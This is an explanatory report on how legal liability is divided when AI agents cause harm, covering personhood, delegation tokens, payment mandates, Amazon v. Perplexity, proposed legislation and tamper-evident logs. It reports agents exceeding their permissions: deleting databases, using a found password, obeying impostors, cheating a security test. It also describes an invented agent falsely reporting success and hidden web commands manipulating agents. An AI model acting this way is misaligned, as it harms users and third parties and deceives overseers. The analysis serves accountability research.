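# Apportioning responsibility between users and AI systems when an agentic task causes harm

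## Who can be made to answer for what an agent does

An AI agent is a software system that plans and takes several actions towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser, a code runner or a payment account. People and firms use agents to book travel, write software, move money and look after records. Some of these tasks end in a loss, such as a deleted file or a payment to the wrong seller. Several people and companies are usually involved in the task, so a court, an insurer or the parties themselves must work out who owes compensation and, if more than one of them does, how to divide it. Lawyers call this division apportionment. Nearly all the law they apply to it is older than AI agents and developed through cases about employees, products, animals and cars.

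### The agent and the parties around it

Most agents work in a loop. A program sends the user's instruction and a list of available tools to a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text). The model writes an action, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The program runs the command and returns the result, which the model uses to write the next action. This repeats until the model reports success or gives up. The user supplies the goal, but the model chooses most of the steps between the instruction and the outcome.

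In *The Phantom Agent*, a law paper from Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, Gervais and Nay (2026) tested what an agent does when its first choices fail. They told it to build a working web server with a login system, and in fifty trials they deliberately broke its environment with missing software, denied file permissions, network port conflicts and corrupted settings. The agent hardly ever just repeated a failed command. It looked for another route, and under the harshest conditions it sometimes switched programming languages. It never changed its goal, even when it gave up. The figures deserve some caution because the experiment covered a single task in an artificial setting, and an AI coding tool built, ran and first evaluated it with little human steering. The pattern still matters for liability, because an agent may do something its user never had in mind when a step is blocked.

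The user is the person or firm whose instruction starts the task. The deployer is the business that sells or runs the agent and sets its permissions, and the developer is the company that trained the underlying model or built the agent software. A tool provider runs a service that the agent calls, such as a payment system. The injured party is whoever suffers the loss, who may be the user or an outsider. One company can fill several of these roles. For example, a firm that builds an agent for its own accounts department is user, deployer and developer at once. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority uses much the same roles, according to *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), a note from an American law firm.

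In an invented case, a bookkeeper (the user) tells an agent to "clear out the old test records". A software firm (the deployer) sells the agent, which runs on a model from another company (the developer). During the task, the agent finds a password in an unrelated file, uses it and deletes the live database of a client (the injured party) without asking anyone for confirmation. The client loses $100,000, but would have lost only $20,000 with a separate backup.

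Similar incidents have been reported. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, described a coding agent that destroyed a company's database in nine seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* described an agent with an even simpler task than the bookkeeper's, which deleted a year of lecture notes along with the syllabus.

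### Four questions about one loss

"Who is responsible for the $100,000?" can mean at least four things: who caused the loss, who deserves blame, who is legally liable, and who ends up paying. The agent's command caused the loss, but so, in a weaker sense, did the instruction, the working password in a file the agent could read, and the lack of a backup. If any one of these had been different, the client would have lost less or nothing. Blame is moral criticism for what someone did or failed to do. Legal liability is a duty to pay for harm, and a person can have that duty without deserving blame. The liable party may not be the one who ends up paying. An insurer may cover the bill, the software firm may recover it through its prices, or the firm may go bankrupt and leave the client with the loss.

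*The responsibility gap*, a 2004 philosophy paper by Matthias, describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. The technician's steering helped cause the accident, but nobody would hold the technician responsible. Society as a whole bears the cost, as it does with other accidents, through means such as taxation and insurance.

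The law can make someone pay for a harm in three main ways. Negligence is a failure to take the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same position, where that failure causes the harm. Someone who sues in negligence has to identify something the defendant did badly, which lawyers call fault. Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. For example, the keeper of a wild animal pays for the injuries it causes even if it was securely fenced in. Vicarious liability is liability for another's wrong because of one's relationship to them. The standard example is an employer who pays for a wrong an employee committed in the course of the job.

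### Why the agent itself cannot pay

None of the three routes can be used against the agent itself. An entity needs legal personality to owe money. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, has described legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations, and Artificial Lawyer's *Should AI Be Granted ‘Legal Personality’?* (2025) lists these as owning property, owing obligations, making contracts, and appearing in court in one's own name. Humans and companies have legal personality, but agents do not. An agent may operate a payment account, but the money belongs to somebody else, so a judgment against the agent would give the client nothing to collect.

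The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert legal group, starts from the same premise in its statement on AI harms. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that, in the Taskforce's view, AI has no legal personality in English law and so cannot itself bear responsibility, though people and businesses can. Some American states have written this into statute. *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* bars government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, an essay on such bills, counts twelve states that have considered them since 2022 and four that have passed them. That essay and The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) both call the laws premature, but they object to closing the question for good. Neither gives an example of a client who could collect money from an agent today.

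Gervais and Nay point out that the laws of several American states allow an AI system to run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. The client can then sue the company, which can own money even though the system still owns nothing.

Businesses have tried to avoid liability by arguing that the agent is separate from them. Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot on its website was a separate entity responsible for its own statements, and lost. California has since enacted AB 316, which bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Lee and colleagues stress that the statute is narrow. Defendants can still argue about causation, what they could have foreseen and the injured party's own fault, and the statute does not create strict liability. In the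 bookkeeper's case, it would deny this defense to all three possible defendants but would not settle which of them should pay.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias argues that if a machine that learns cannot answer for what it does, perhaps nobody can. He starts from the premise that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual settles who had control because it specifies what the machine will do. The operator answers for whatever the machine does within that specification, and the manufacturer answers for the rest. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the candle's maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

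A learning machine has no fixed specification, because it changes its own rules as it works. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a business meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had altered its own settings since the sale and that nobody could have predicted this particular delay. Matthias calls it a responsibility gap when no one had enough control over the machine to be fairly held responsible. Society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or find a new way to deal with the gap.

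The argument is much stronger about blame than about money, but Matthias says he will mostly not distinguish moral from legal responsibility. Strict and vicarious liability fall on people who had no control over the particular act, so a lack of control does not by itself leave the client with nobody to sue. Negligence does require something like control, but control over an earlier choice is enough. Matthias allows that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without advertising its dangers, then sets this aside as "a different point". It may well be the main point for a court, because even if nobody chose to delete the client's database, somebody decided what the agent could open and whether it had to stop and ask. He also dismisses statistical prediction, correctly noting that knowing how 97% of lifts perform guarantees nothing about any one of them, but an insurer doesn't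 need that guarantee to set a premium.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into four: gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility (the sense of a duty to prevent harm). The Law Commission has a narrower concern. It warns of "liability gaps", in which no human or company is liable for what an AI system did, as Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) reports. The size of these gaps is open to dispute. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded in its final statement that English law can largely handle AI harm without a special regime, according to SCL's summary, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026).

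*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) describes a problem that seems more likely in practice, where responsibility dissipates across developers, deployers and users, often without any of them falling far enough short to count as at fault. The bookkeeper can blame the software firm, the firm can blame the model company, and the model company can blame both.

### Status and attribution

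Gervais and Nay think that legal status and attribution are separate questions, and that confusing them makes it seem that either the machine is guilty or no one is. Status concerns whether an entity is a legal person, with rights and standing, while attribution concerns whose conduct an act counts as, and with what intent. American statutes on electronic contracts already separate the two. Software with no legal status can conclude a contract that no human has reviewed, and the contract binds whoever used the software for that purpose, because the decision to deploy it supplies the intent.

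Gervais and Nay argue that a court can attribute intent to an agent's conduct without in effect making the agent a legal person. Personhood brings a whole package of consequences, whereas attribution applies one legal doctrine at a time, so the same conduct can count as intentional in tort, the law of civil wrongs, but not in a criminal trial. Attribution also leaves responsibility with a human or a company rather than with the AI.

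Gervais and Nay offer five factors for deciding when to treat an agent's conduct as intentional for some legal purpose. The first, autonomy and initiative, is the distance between what a human directed and what the system did. That distance is considerable in the bookkeeper's case, because the instruction to "clear out the old test records" included nothing about passwords or live data. The second, goal persistence, is whether the system adapts to get around obstacles, which looks less like an accident than an isolated slip does. The third, inducement of reliance, depends on whether the designers set out to win the user's trust, which the facts of the bookkeeper's case don't show. The fourth, opacity, is how hard the behaviour is to explain, even for the people who built the system. When it is very hard to explain, Gervais and Nay would not require proof that some human intended the specific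 act. The fifth, deployment context, lowers the threshold for treating conduct as intentional in fields such as finance and health care, or where the system deals with children.

As Lee and colleagues note, no court has adopted these factors as a legal test. The factors are also unweighted, and a client who sues in negligence does not have to prove intent anyway. The client can still use the more basic argument that the agent's conduct is evidence about the choices of the people behind it. Gervais and Nay observe that developers shape behaviour through training, deployers set safeguards and access, and users decide whether to rely on the result, and they conclude that responsibility "should be distributed accordingly". Nearly everything in dispute between the bookkeeper and the two companies concerns what "accordingly" means.

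### The case for agents that answer for themselves

It may be impossible to find a human to answer for some agents. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and harms someone years after its owner's death. Other owners may hide behind anonymous shell companies. Leibo and colleagues argue that requiring every agent to have a named owner would not be enough, because owners die or vanish, and an owner who can be found may plead that he neither controlled nor foresaw the decision.

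Leibo and colleagues compare holding an AI agent liable to the way maritime law treats a ship. Maritime law allows a claim against the ship itself, so a court can arrest it and, if no owner appears to meet the claim, sell it to pay the judgment. The rule doesn't assume that the ship is conscious. It was practical because owners were often abroad and hard to reach, while the ship was in the harbour. Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so an agent could be subject to sanctions without gaining the right to vote. A court might seize its operating capital or cut it off from networks. For agents with a known owner, they suggest a "digital peculium", named after the fund that a Roman master set aside for a slave to trade with. The agent would have to carry capital or insurance against the damage it might do.

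*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal form called the "A-corp" for identifying AI agents and making them liable. It argues that penalties can work on agents whether or not they feel fear or desire, because agents are goal-oriented, meaning that their behaviour tends to bring about particular states of affairs. Gervais and Nay are unpersuaded by AI personhood because, they argue, the financial risk falls on the developer or deployer anyway, and an artificial person would draw blame away from the humans who keep control.

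In the bookkeeper's case, the opponents of legal personhood for agents have the stronger argument. A claim against the agent gets the client nothing unless someone has set aside money to pay it, and the obvious candidate is a company the client can already sue. A peculium might even leave the client worse off. In Roman law it capped the master's liability at the value of the fund, and if a modern version did the same, the client would bear any part of the $100,000 loss that the fund didn't cover. An ordinary insurance policy could supply the same money without creating a new legal person.

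Attribution requires someone to attribute the conduct to, so it fails when an agent has no identifiable owner. It is less clear whether the remedy used against ships would work in that case, since a ship fetches a price at auction and cannot copy itself. Leibo and colleagues concede that a sanctioned agent might clone itself and obtain new credentials, so they would want persistent identities, each tied to a substantial financial stake. An agent that earns its own income could perhaps post such a stake. But an agent that someone has registered and funded can usually be traced, and the scheme still needs a way to catch agents that never register.

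Leibo and colleagues expect ownerless agents to become common, though they offer scenarios rather than counts. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes how three Harvard researchers use categories from medieval English animal law to sort AI systems by risk and by whether anyone is accountable for them. Dogs have owners who answer for them, foxes are unowned but tolerable, and wolves are dangerous and unowned. Farrar's closest example of a wolf is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in an attempt to cheat on a security test. Those agents slipped out of control, but they clearly had an owner. The bookkeeper's agent is also a dog, though three different parties might count as its owner.

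## Establishing who gave the instruction and what it allowed

A claim over the deleted database first requires proof that the instruction to "clear out the old test records" came from the bookkeeper, not from someone else using the bookkeeper's account, and proof of what the instruction permitted. Both are much easier to prove if the parties settled them before the task ran. Most proposals for doing so follow the same steps. A company checks who a person is and ties an account to that person. The agent receives its own identifier, and the user gives it a limited permission. The website or database then checks that permission before it lets the agent act.

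### Tying an account to a person

The easiest identity check is a payment card on file. It shows that someone entered valid card details and that the issuing bank approved a charge. Banks normally know who their customers are, so an investigator with a court order can often trace the card to a name. But the card may be stolen, borrowed or prepaid, and a company card identifies the company but not the employee who gave the instruction.

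A document check goes further by using software to compare the applicant's photograph of a passport or driving licence with a live image of their face. A successful check connects the account to a named person on the day it opened. Forged papers and synthetic video can defeat it, and even a perfect check is no evidence of who uses the account a year later. The Digital Identity Guidelines of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that writes technical standards, therefore grade identity proofing and authentication separately. Identity proofing establishes who the applicant is, while authentication establishes at each login that the same person has come back, or at least someone with the same password, phone or security key.

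A thief who takes over an account gets the benefit of the real user's identity check, saved card and saved permissions, so every instruction the thief gives looks genuine. A passkey, which is a secret that stays on the user's device and that a fake login page cannot capture, makes the theft harder, as does requiring a fresh login before a large payment. Neither does much to stop a colleague from using an unlocked laptop. If the bookkeeper denied giving the instruction, the software firm could show that it came from the bookkeeper's account, and the dispute would then be about who else could get into that account.

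### Identifying the agent and limiting its permission

An account identifies a customer, who may be running twenty agents at once, so it may not show which agent acted. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose an identifier for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. They compare it to an aircraft identifier, which picks out one particular Boeing 747 and also leads to information about other 747s. An agent's identifier could lead to the safety certificates and past incidents of the system it runs on. An investigator would know whom to investigate after an accident, and a bystander would know whom to ask to shut the agent down during one. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most warranted where a system can have a large impact, for instance by moving money or contacting people.

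An identifier of this kind shows which agent acted, but not who instructed it or within what limits. It is also only a label that another agent could copy, unless a digital signature backs it up. The sender's software signs a message by combining it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since.

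*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) links an agent to its user with three signed tokens. The scheme extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "sign in with" buttons and the permission screens that let one app read a user's data in another. The first token identifies the user and the second identifies the agent. The third, the delegation token, refers to the other two and states what this user allows this agent to do and for how long. A website that receives all three checks the signatures, confirms that the delegation has not expired and that the user has not withdrawn it, and compares the agent's request with the permitted scope. If any check fails, the website can refuse the request.

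What an instruction allowed is harder to establish than who gave it, because people give instructions in ordinary language, whereas a computer enforces lists of files and permitted actions. South and colleagues suggest translating the instructions into such lists, which at least gives the user something to read before the agent starts. For example, "Clear out the old test records" might become permission, until Friday, to delete files more than a year old in one named folder. A bookkeeper who approved that would have good evidence that they never permitted the agent to delete a client's live database.

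The same delegation would probably not have protected the database, though, because the agent found a working password, and anyone with the password can get into a database that requires nothing else. A delegation restricts an agent only at services that check for one, or inside software that the deployer has built to enforce it. Whether or not it is enforced, it is useful evidence of what the user allowed.

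### A payment mandate worked through

Payment companies have taken the idea furthest, because amounts, sellers and dates are easy to write down. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with more than sixty other organisations. It relies on mandates, which are signed records of what a user has allowed an agent to do. If the user is present at the purchase, the agent assembles a basket and the user signs the exact items and price. If the user will be away, the user signs the limits in advance and the agent buys when it finds something that meets them. The card network and the bank also receive a record showing that an agent took part and whether a human was present.

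The card networks' own schemes address related problems. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token tied to a particular agent, so a thief who copies the token cannot simply use it elsewhere. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has the agent sign its requests to a shop's website, which lets the shop tell an approved agent from an unknown bot. The shop still needs the mandate to find out whether the customer wanted a printer.

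Suppose the bookkeeper does want a printer, in a task unrelated to the deleted database. The bookkeeper signs a mandate to buy one laser printer from a seller called Northgate Office Supplies, for no more than $600 including delivery, by 30 June. On 12 June the agent finds a printer there for $560 and presents the mandate. The seller and the payment system check the signature, name, amount and date, and the sale goes through. Each of them keeps a copy of the mandate.

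| Later dispute | Does the mandate settle it? |
|---|---|
| The agent paid $640 | Yes. The payment was over the limit. |
| The agent bought from another shop | Yes. The mandate named Northgate only. |
| The agent paid on 2 July | Yes. The permission had expired. |
| The agent bought two printers | Yes, because the mandate covered one. A mandate with only a price limit might leave this open. |
| The bookkeeper denies approving anything | Partly. The bookkeeper's key signed the mandate, but someone else may have had the device. |
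| The printer does not fit the office's ink supplies | No. The mandate did not mention ink. |
| A web page manipulated the agent into choosing a poor model at $599 | No. The purchase was within every limit. |

The mandate works well for terms a computer can check against a number or a name, but poorly for judging whether a purchase was sensible. Davis Wright Tremaine, an American law firm, gives the example of a request to "book a good hotel in New York" that leads to a much more expensive booking than the user expected. A price limit would resolve a dispute about the cost, but not about whether the hotel was good.

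Even the clear rows show only that the agent went outside its permission. Who bears the payment depends on payment law and the parties' contracts. Mandates can also work against the people who sign them. If the software firm's form suggests a limit of $5,000 and the bookkeeper accepts it without much thought, the firm can later point to the signature. Reading a mandate fairly would require considering who drafted it and how clearly the screen explained it.

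### Agents that obey the wrong person

A valid permission from the right user is of limited value if the agent then follows someone else's instructions. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave a group of agents email accounts, a chat server, file storage and the ability to run commands. Twenty researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks, often trying to make them fail. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and could change or withdraw its permissions. In some of the eleven main case studies, agents carried out instructions from people who were not their owners. The agents were also vulnerable to people who posed as the owner.

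These agents were unusually exposed because they had no restrictions on their tools, and some could run commands with an administrator's powers. A search for failures can show that one is possible but not how often it would happen in ordinary use, and some of the researchers' attempts did not succeed. Still, careful configuration only partly removes the weakness, because a language model receives both its owner's instructions and a stranger's messages as text, and a display name in a chat window does not prove authority. It is probably safer to put the check outside the model, in ordinary software that runs a sensitive command only if it arrives with the owner's credential.

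Some actions have no obvious human instruction behind them. The software that Shapira and colleagues used woke each agent every thirty minutes, by default, to work through a checklist. The agents could edit that checklist and even their own operating instructions, so an agent could act on text it had written itself, hours after its owner last sent a message. This rarely happened in the study, where humans started most of the activity and the scheduling often broke down. If it becomes common, a record that the task ran under the bookkeeper's account will be weak evidence that the bookkeeper asked for it. An expiry date on the delegation would at least limit how long an old instruction could keep producing new actions.

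Anonymous operators are a harder problem. Someone can download a model, run it on a rented server and give it no identifier. Chan and colleagues' scheme depends on deployers choosing to take part, and an operator planning a fraud has a strong reason not to. Websites can make registration a condition of full access by refusing agents without credentials, or by letting them read pages but not buy anything. This works only if the agent needs access that the website controls and the website can detect that it is dealing with an agent.

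### Permission from the user but not from the website

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI company, concerns an agent that did not identify itself. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent that can shop for its user. The user gives the task and has an Amazon account, so the user's permission is not in doubt. But Amazon did not give permission, and before Comet's release it told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not enter Amazon's store. In October 2025, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of persistently refusing to operate transparently (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Comet did not use a user-agent string, the short label by which a browser identifies itself to a website, to show that an agent was active. That label would have let Amazon block the agent.

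Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian statute. It could rely on a 2016 decision in Facebook's case against a company called Power Ventures, in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform may shut out a third party even where users have voluntarily shared their logins (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). In March 2026 a district judge found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's, and granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continued.

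The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August 2026. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote for the court and began with the word "whoever" in the federal statute. The word refers to a person, and the agent is a tool, so the court had to decide who used the tool to enter Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's machine. It takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next but never communicate directly with Amazon's servers. Smith concluded on these facts that it is the user who accesses Amazon, with the agent's help. He added that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for assisting Perplexity.

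The decision concerns only "access" under the two hacking statutes, and Smith rules out reading it to make users responsible for whatever their agents do. It leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, or whether a different record might show that the company controlled the agent closely enough to have accessed Amazon's servers itself. The result also depends heavily on where the software runs. If the agent had done the same shopping from Perplexity's own computers, the answer might well have been different, although the user would have noticed no difference.

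Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something its own servers contradicted. This could matter a good deal because Smith tied the decision closely to the record before him.

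The day before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta. Constantin quotes Amazon's warning to Muse's users that access by an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". A user whose agent accesses the site anyway may therefore be the one who breaks the contract. Smith had noted that his ruling did not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service.

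Both sides have a reasonable point about who should decide. Amazon argues that a business may choose whether to deal with intermediaries, as a restaurant may with a delivery app, and it says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta denies that Muse can see passwords. Smith thought a ban on Comet would impair consumer choice, and Amazon sells AI agents of its own. Whoever is right, a user cannot give an agent permission that only someone else can grant. The bookkeeper could authorise an agent to delete the bookkeeper's own test records, but could not alone authorise anyone to delete the client's data.

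### The AI AGENT Act and NIST's standards

Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate discussion draft from June 2026, would take much of this choice away from the largest websites. It covers platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. Their users could appoint an agent to shop, post and manage settings on the same terms as the users themselves. The permission would have to be documented, limited in scope and revocable. Agent providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. A platform could turn away agents that repeatedly facilitated fraud or whose providers had not registered.

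Several of the draft's duties bear directly on later disputes. An agent would have to keep real-time records of its actions, show them to the user on request, and follow the user's directions and "reasonable expectations". It could not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's express and specific permission. No contract could waive these duties. *AI AGENT Act*, a summary from Senator Mark Warner's office, adds that agents must make clear to third-party websites that they have valid authorisation. Comet's approach would be hard to reconcile with that aim. Yet Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill envisages a separate entrance for agents and does not address an agent that controls the user's browser and acts "as" the user.

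Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026. It was pending before the Senate Commerce Committee when Davis Wright Tremaine analysed it, so none of these duties is yet law. The firm notes that the bill does not specify when an agent can legally bind its user, or how to divide losses when an authenticated agent does something nobody authorised. A provider that repeatedly broke the rules could face penalties or lose its registration, but a customer left with a wrong purchase would need another law to recover the money.

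The technical standards are at an early stage too. In February 2026 NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative which, as Shapira and colleagues note, prioritises agent identity, authorisation and security. That month its cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper on identifying and authorising agents and asked for comments. Warner's draft would give NIST 180 days from enactment to pick open protocols, or write model standards where none exist, for delegation credentials, agent identity checks, immediate revocation and auditable records. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* observed that the discussion draft's prerequisites were not yet in place. Until websites accept a common format, one site may be unable to verify a delegation that another can.

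### What traceability costs

Requiring a passport from everyone who uses an agent would be the simplest way to make every agent traceable, but it would exclude the around 800 million people who, by World Bank estimates, have no official proof of identity. It would also burden people with good reasons to hide their names, such as someone researching how to leave a violent partner. Companies would have to store large collections of identity documents, which thieves would try to steal. And if an agent showed the same identifier to every website, those websites could combine their records to track its user.

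*Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for people to prove online that they are real without revealing who they are. A trusted issuer, such as a government, checks that each applicant is a real person and gives them only one credential. The holder can then use cryptography to prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing which one. Each website sees a different pseudonym, so two websites cannot match their records, but a person banned from one of them cannot return with new accounts. If users could lend this proof to their agents, a website could limit how many agents each person runs.

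This helps against swarms of fake customers but does little for someone trying to recover a loss. A client who learns that some real person stood behind the agent still does not know whom to sue. One compromise is for the issuer, or another trusted body, to keep the link between pseudonym and name and disclose it only under a court order. The injured party could then find a defendant, but this would recreate the store of identities that the design was meant to avoid, and people would have to trust the body holding it to resist improper requests.

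Most commercial agents probably don't need anything so elaborate. The deployer usually has a paying customer and can keep that customer's details private until a court asks for them, while websites receive only a signed delegation with the agent's identifier and limits. The FTC register in Warner's draft likewise lists agent providers, not their customers. Awkwardly, though, the draft also counts any user who runs an agent on their own behalf as a provider, so a hobbyist with a home-made shopping agent would have to register with the FTC before using the new interfaces, while a large company's customer would not.

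The strength of the identity check could instead depend on what the agent can do. Reading public web pages would need no proof of identity. An agent that can spend thousands of dollars or delete a business's records would need a stronger check, because it may harm a stranger who never agreed to deal with an anonymous user. The bookkeeper's agent would need one of the strictest checks, whatever the bookkeeper meant by "test records".

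## Keeping records that can show who caused what

A signed delegation can show only what the bookkeeper allowed before the task began. Establishing how the agent came to open an unrelated file, use the password in it and delete a client's database requires the interaction log, a timed record of instructions, agent outputs, tool calls, approvals and system changes during the task. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) makes this log the main evidence for dividing responsibility, because users' private intentions are hard to prove and nobody can yet reliably read a model's reasons from its internal workings. Ordinary software logs are often a poor substitute, since engineers design them to find bugs and the company that writes them can usually edit them.

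### What to record

Each field in the log should help to answer a question that the parties are likely to dispute.

| Field | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Exact instructions, including later messages | What did the user ask for? |
| System prompt (the deployer's standing instructions to the model) | What had the deployer told the agent to do or avoid? |
| Versions of the model, agent software and tools | Which product acted, and who supplied it? |
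| Settings, such as whether the agent must ask before deleting | Who chose how freely the agent could act? |
| Permissions in force | What could the agent open, change or spend? |
| Retrieved content and its source | Did a file, web page or stranger's message mislead the agent? |
| Tool calls and their results | What did the agent do, and in what order? |
| Approvals, with the screen the user saw | Did a person agree to this action, knowing what it was? |
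| Warnings | Who had notice of the danger and carried on? |
| Changes to outside systems | What did the injured party lose, and when? |

Versions and settings need to be recorded when the task runs because they can change afterward. A software firm may rewrite its system prompt a week after an accident, and a model company may replace the model behind the same product name. Inspecting the product later would then reveal little about the version that deleted the database. The log can hold a short identifier for each version, as long as someone keeps the full text or software that the identifier refers to.

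When an agent retrieves content, the log should record the address, the time of retrieval, and either a copy of the content or a way to check a copy that someone else kept. If a web page contains a hidden command and the agent follows it, a log of only the agent's actions will make it look as if the model came up with the bad idea unprompted. The copy is needed because the page's owner may remove the command the next day.

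*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes recording eight fields for every action. The fields distinguish between the action the model proposed, the command that ran, and the effect. This distinction could matter a good deal. If a model proposes deleting a test folder and a faulty tool deletes the folder above it, a log of the effect alone would point to the wrong company.

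Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's written reasoning out of the log because it varies between models and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and a model company's contract may forbid logging it. Yao's definition of the log includes intermediate reasoning steps. These would help in some disputes, for instance if the agent had written that the client's database looked like test data, but such text is not a reliable account of why a model acted. A log without it can still show which file the agent opened and what it did next, which is most of what the client needs.

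A log entry that reads "approved" doesn't show what the user saw or whether they read it. Yao discusses a *New York Times* report about a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao would have a court examine the instruction, the negotiation, the payment terms, any approvals and the warnings on screen to see whether the man had a meaningful chance to check the commitment. For this, the log needs to include the words and the amount on the screen, and preferably the times when the screen appeared and the user clicked, since a gap of half a second suggests that the user didn't read it.

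Separate, labelled fields also make a long log much easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain text log from one of their invented incidents for the safety check that had examined a harmful action. The search returned 79 entries, only one of them correct, while a query on a labelled field returned only the correct entry. They wrote the queries themselves and did not test a mature commercial logging product, so the gap in practice is likely to be smaller.

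### A log for the bookkeeper's task

A shortened log of the bookkeeper's task might look like this. The software firm's system writes every line except line 6, which comes from the server that hosts the client's database.

| Line | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:05 | The bookkeeper's account sends the instruction "clear out the old test records". |
| 2 | 14:02:06 | The task starts with model version 4.1, agent software 2.8 and system prompt 12. The agent may read and delete files in the shared folder. Confirmation before deletion is off, which is the software firm's default. |
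| 3 | 14:03:40 | The agent opens "setup-notes" in the shared folder. The file contains a database password. |
| 4 | 14:03:52 | The agent logs in to the database "client-live" with that password. The server accepts it. |
| 5 | 14:03:58 | The agent sends a command to delete the database. It requests no approval and shows no warning. |
| 6 | 14:03:59 | The database server deletes "client-live". |
| 7 | 14:04:10 | The agent tells the bookkeeper that it has removed the old test records. |

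This record still has gaps. Line 3 identifies the file but not the person who saved a password in it, which the file's version history might show. The log doesn't show why the client had no separate backup, although the missing backup accounts for $80,000 of the loss. Line 7 is false, so an investigator who had only the agent's own report would think the task had gone well.

### Making alterations detectable

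The software firm has a motive to alter this log, perhaps by inserting a line in which the bookkeeper approved the deletion. A hash chain makes such a change detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint that is always the same for that text and almost certainly different for any other. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint.

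In a toy version that can be worked by hand, the words READ, LOGIN, DELETE and REPORT stand for lines 3, 4, 5 and 7. Each letter counts as its position in the alphabet, so READ adds up to 18 + 5 + 1 + 4 = 28. To get each fingerprint, we multiply the previous fingerprint by 10, add the word's total, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. The first entry has no predecessor, so we start from 0 and its fingerprint is 28. LOGIN adds up to 57, and 10 × 28 + 57 = 337, which leaves a remainder of 46.

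Now suppose the firm replaces LOGIN with ASK, to suggest that the agent asked for permission at that point.

| Entry | Word total | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| READ | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| LOGIN, changed to ASK | 57, changed to 31 | 46 | 20 |
| DELETE | 51 | 26 | 57 |
| REPORT | 92 | 61 | 80 |

The firm changed one word, but every later fingerprint changed too. Anyone who noted the final 61 on the day of the task can recalculate the chain and see that the edited log ends in 80. The toy function has only 97 possible results, so a forger could quickly find another word that makes the log end in 61. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2<sup>256</sup> possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to forge a match.

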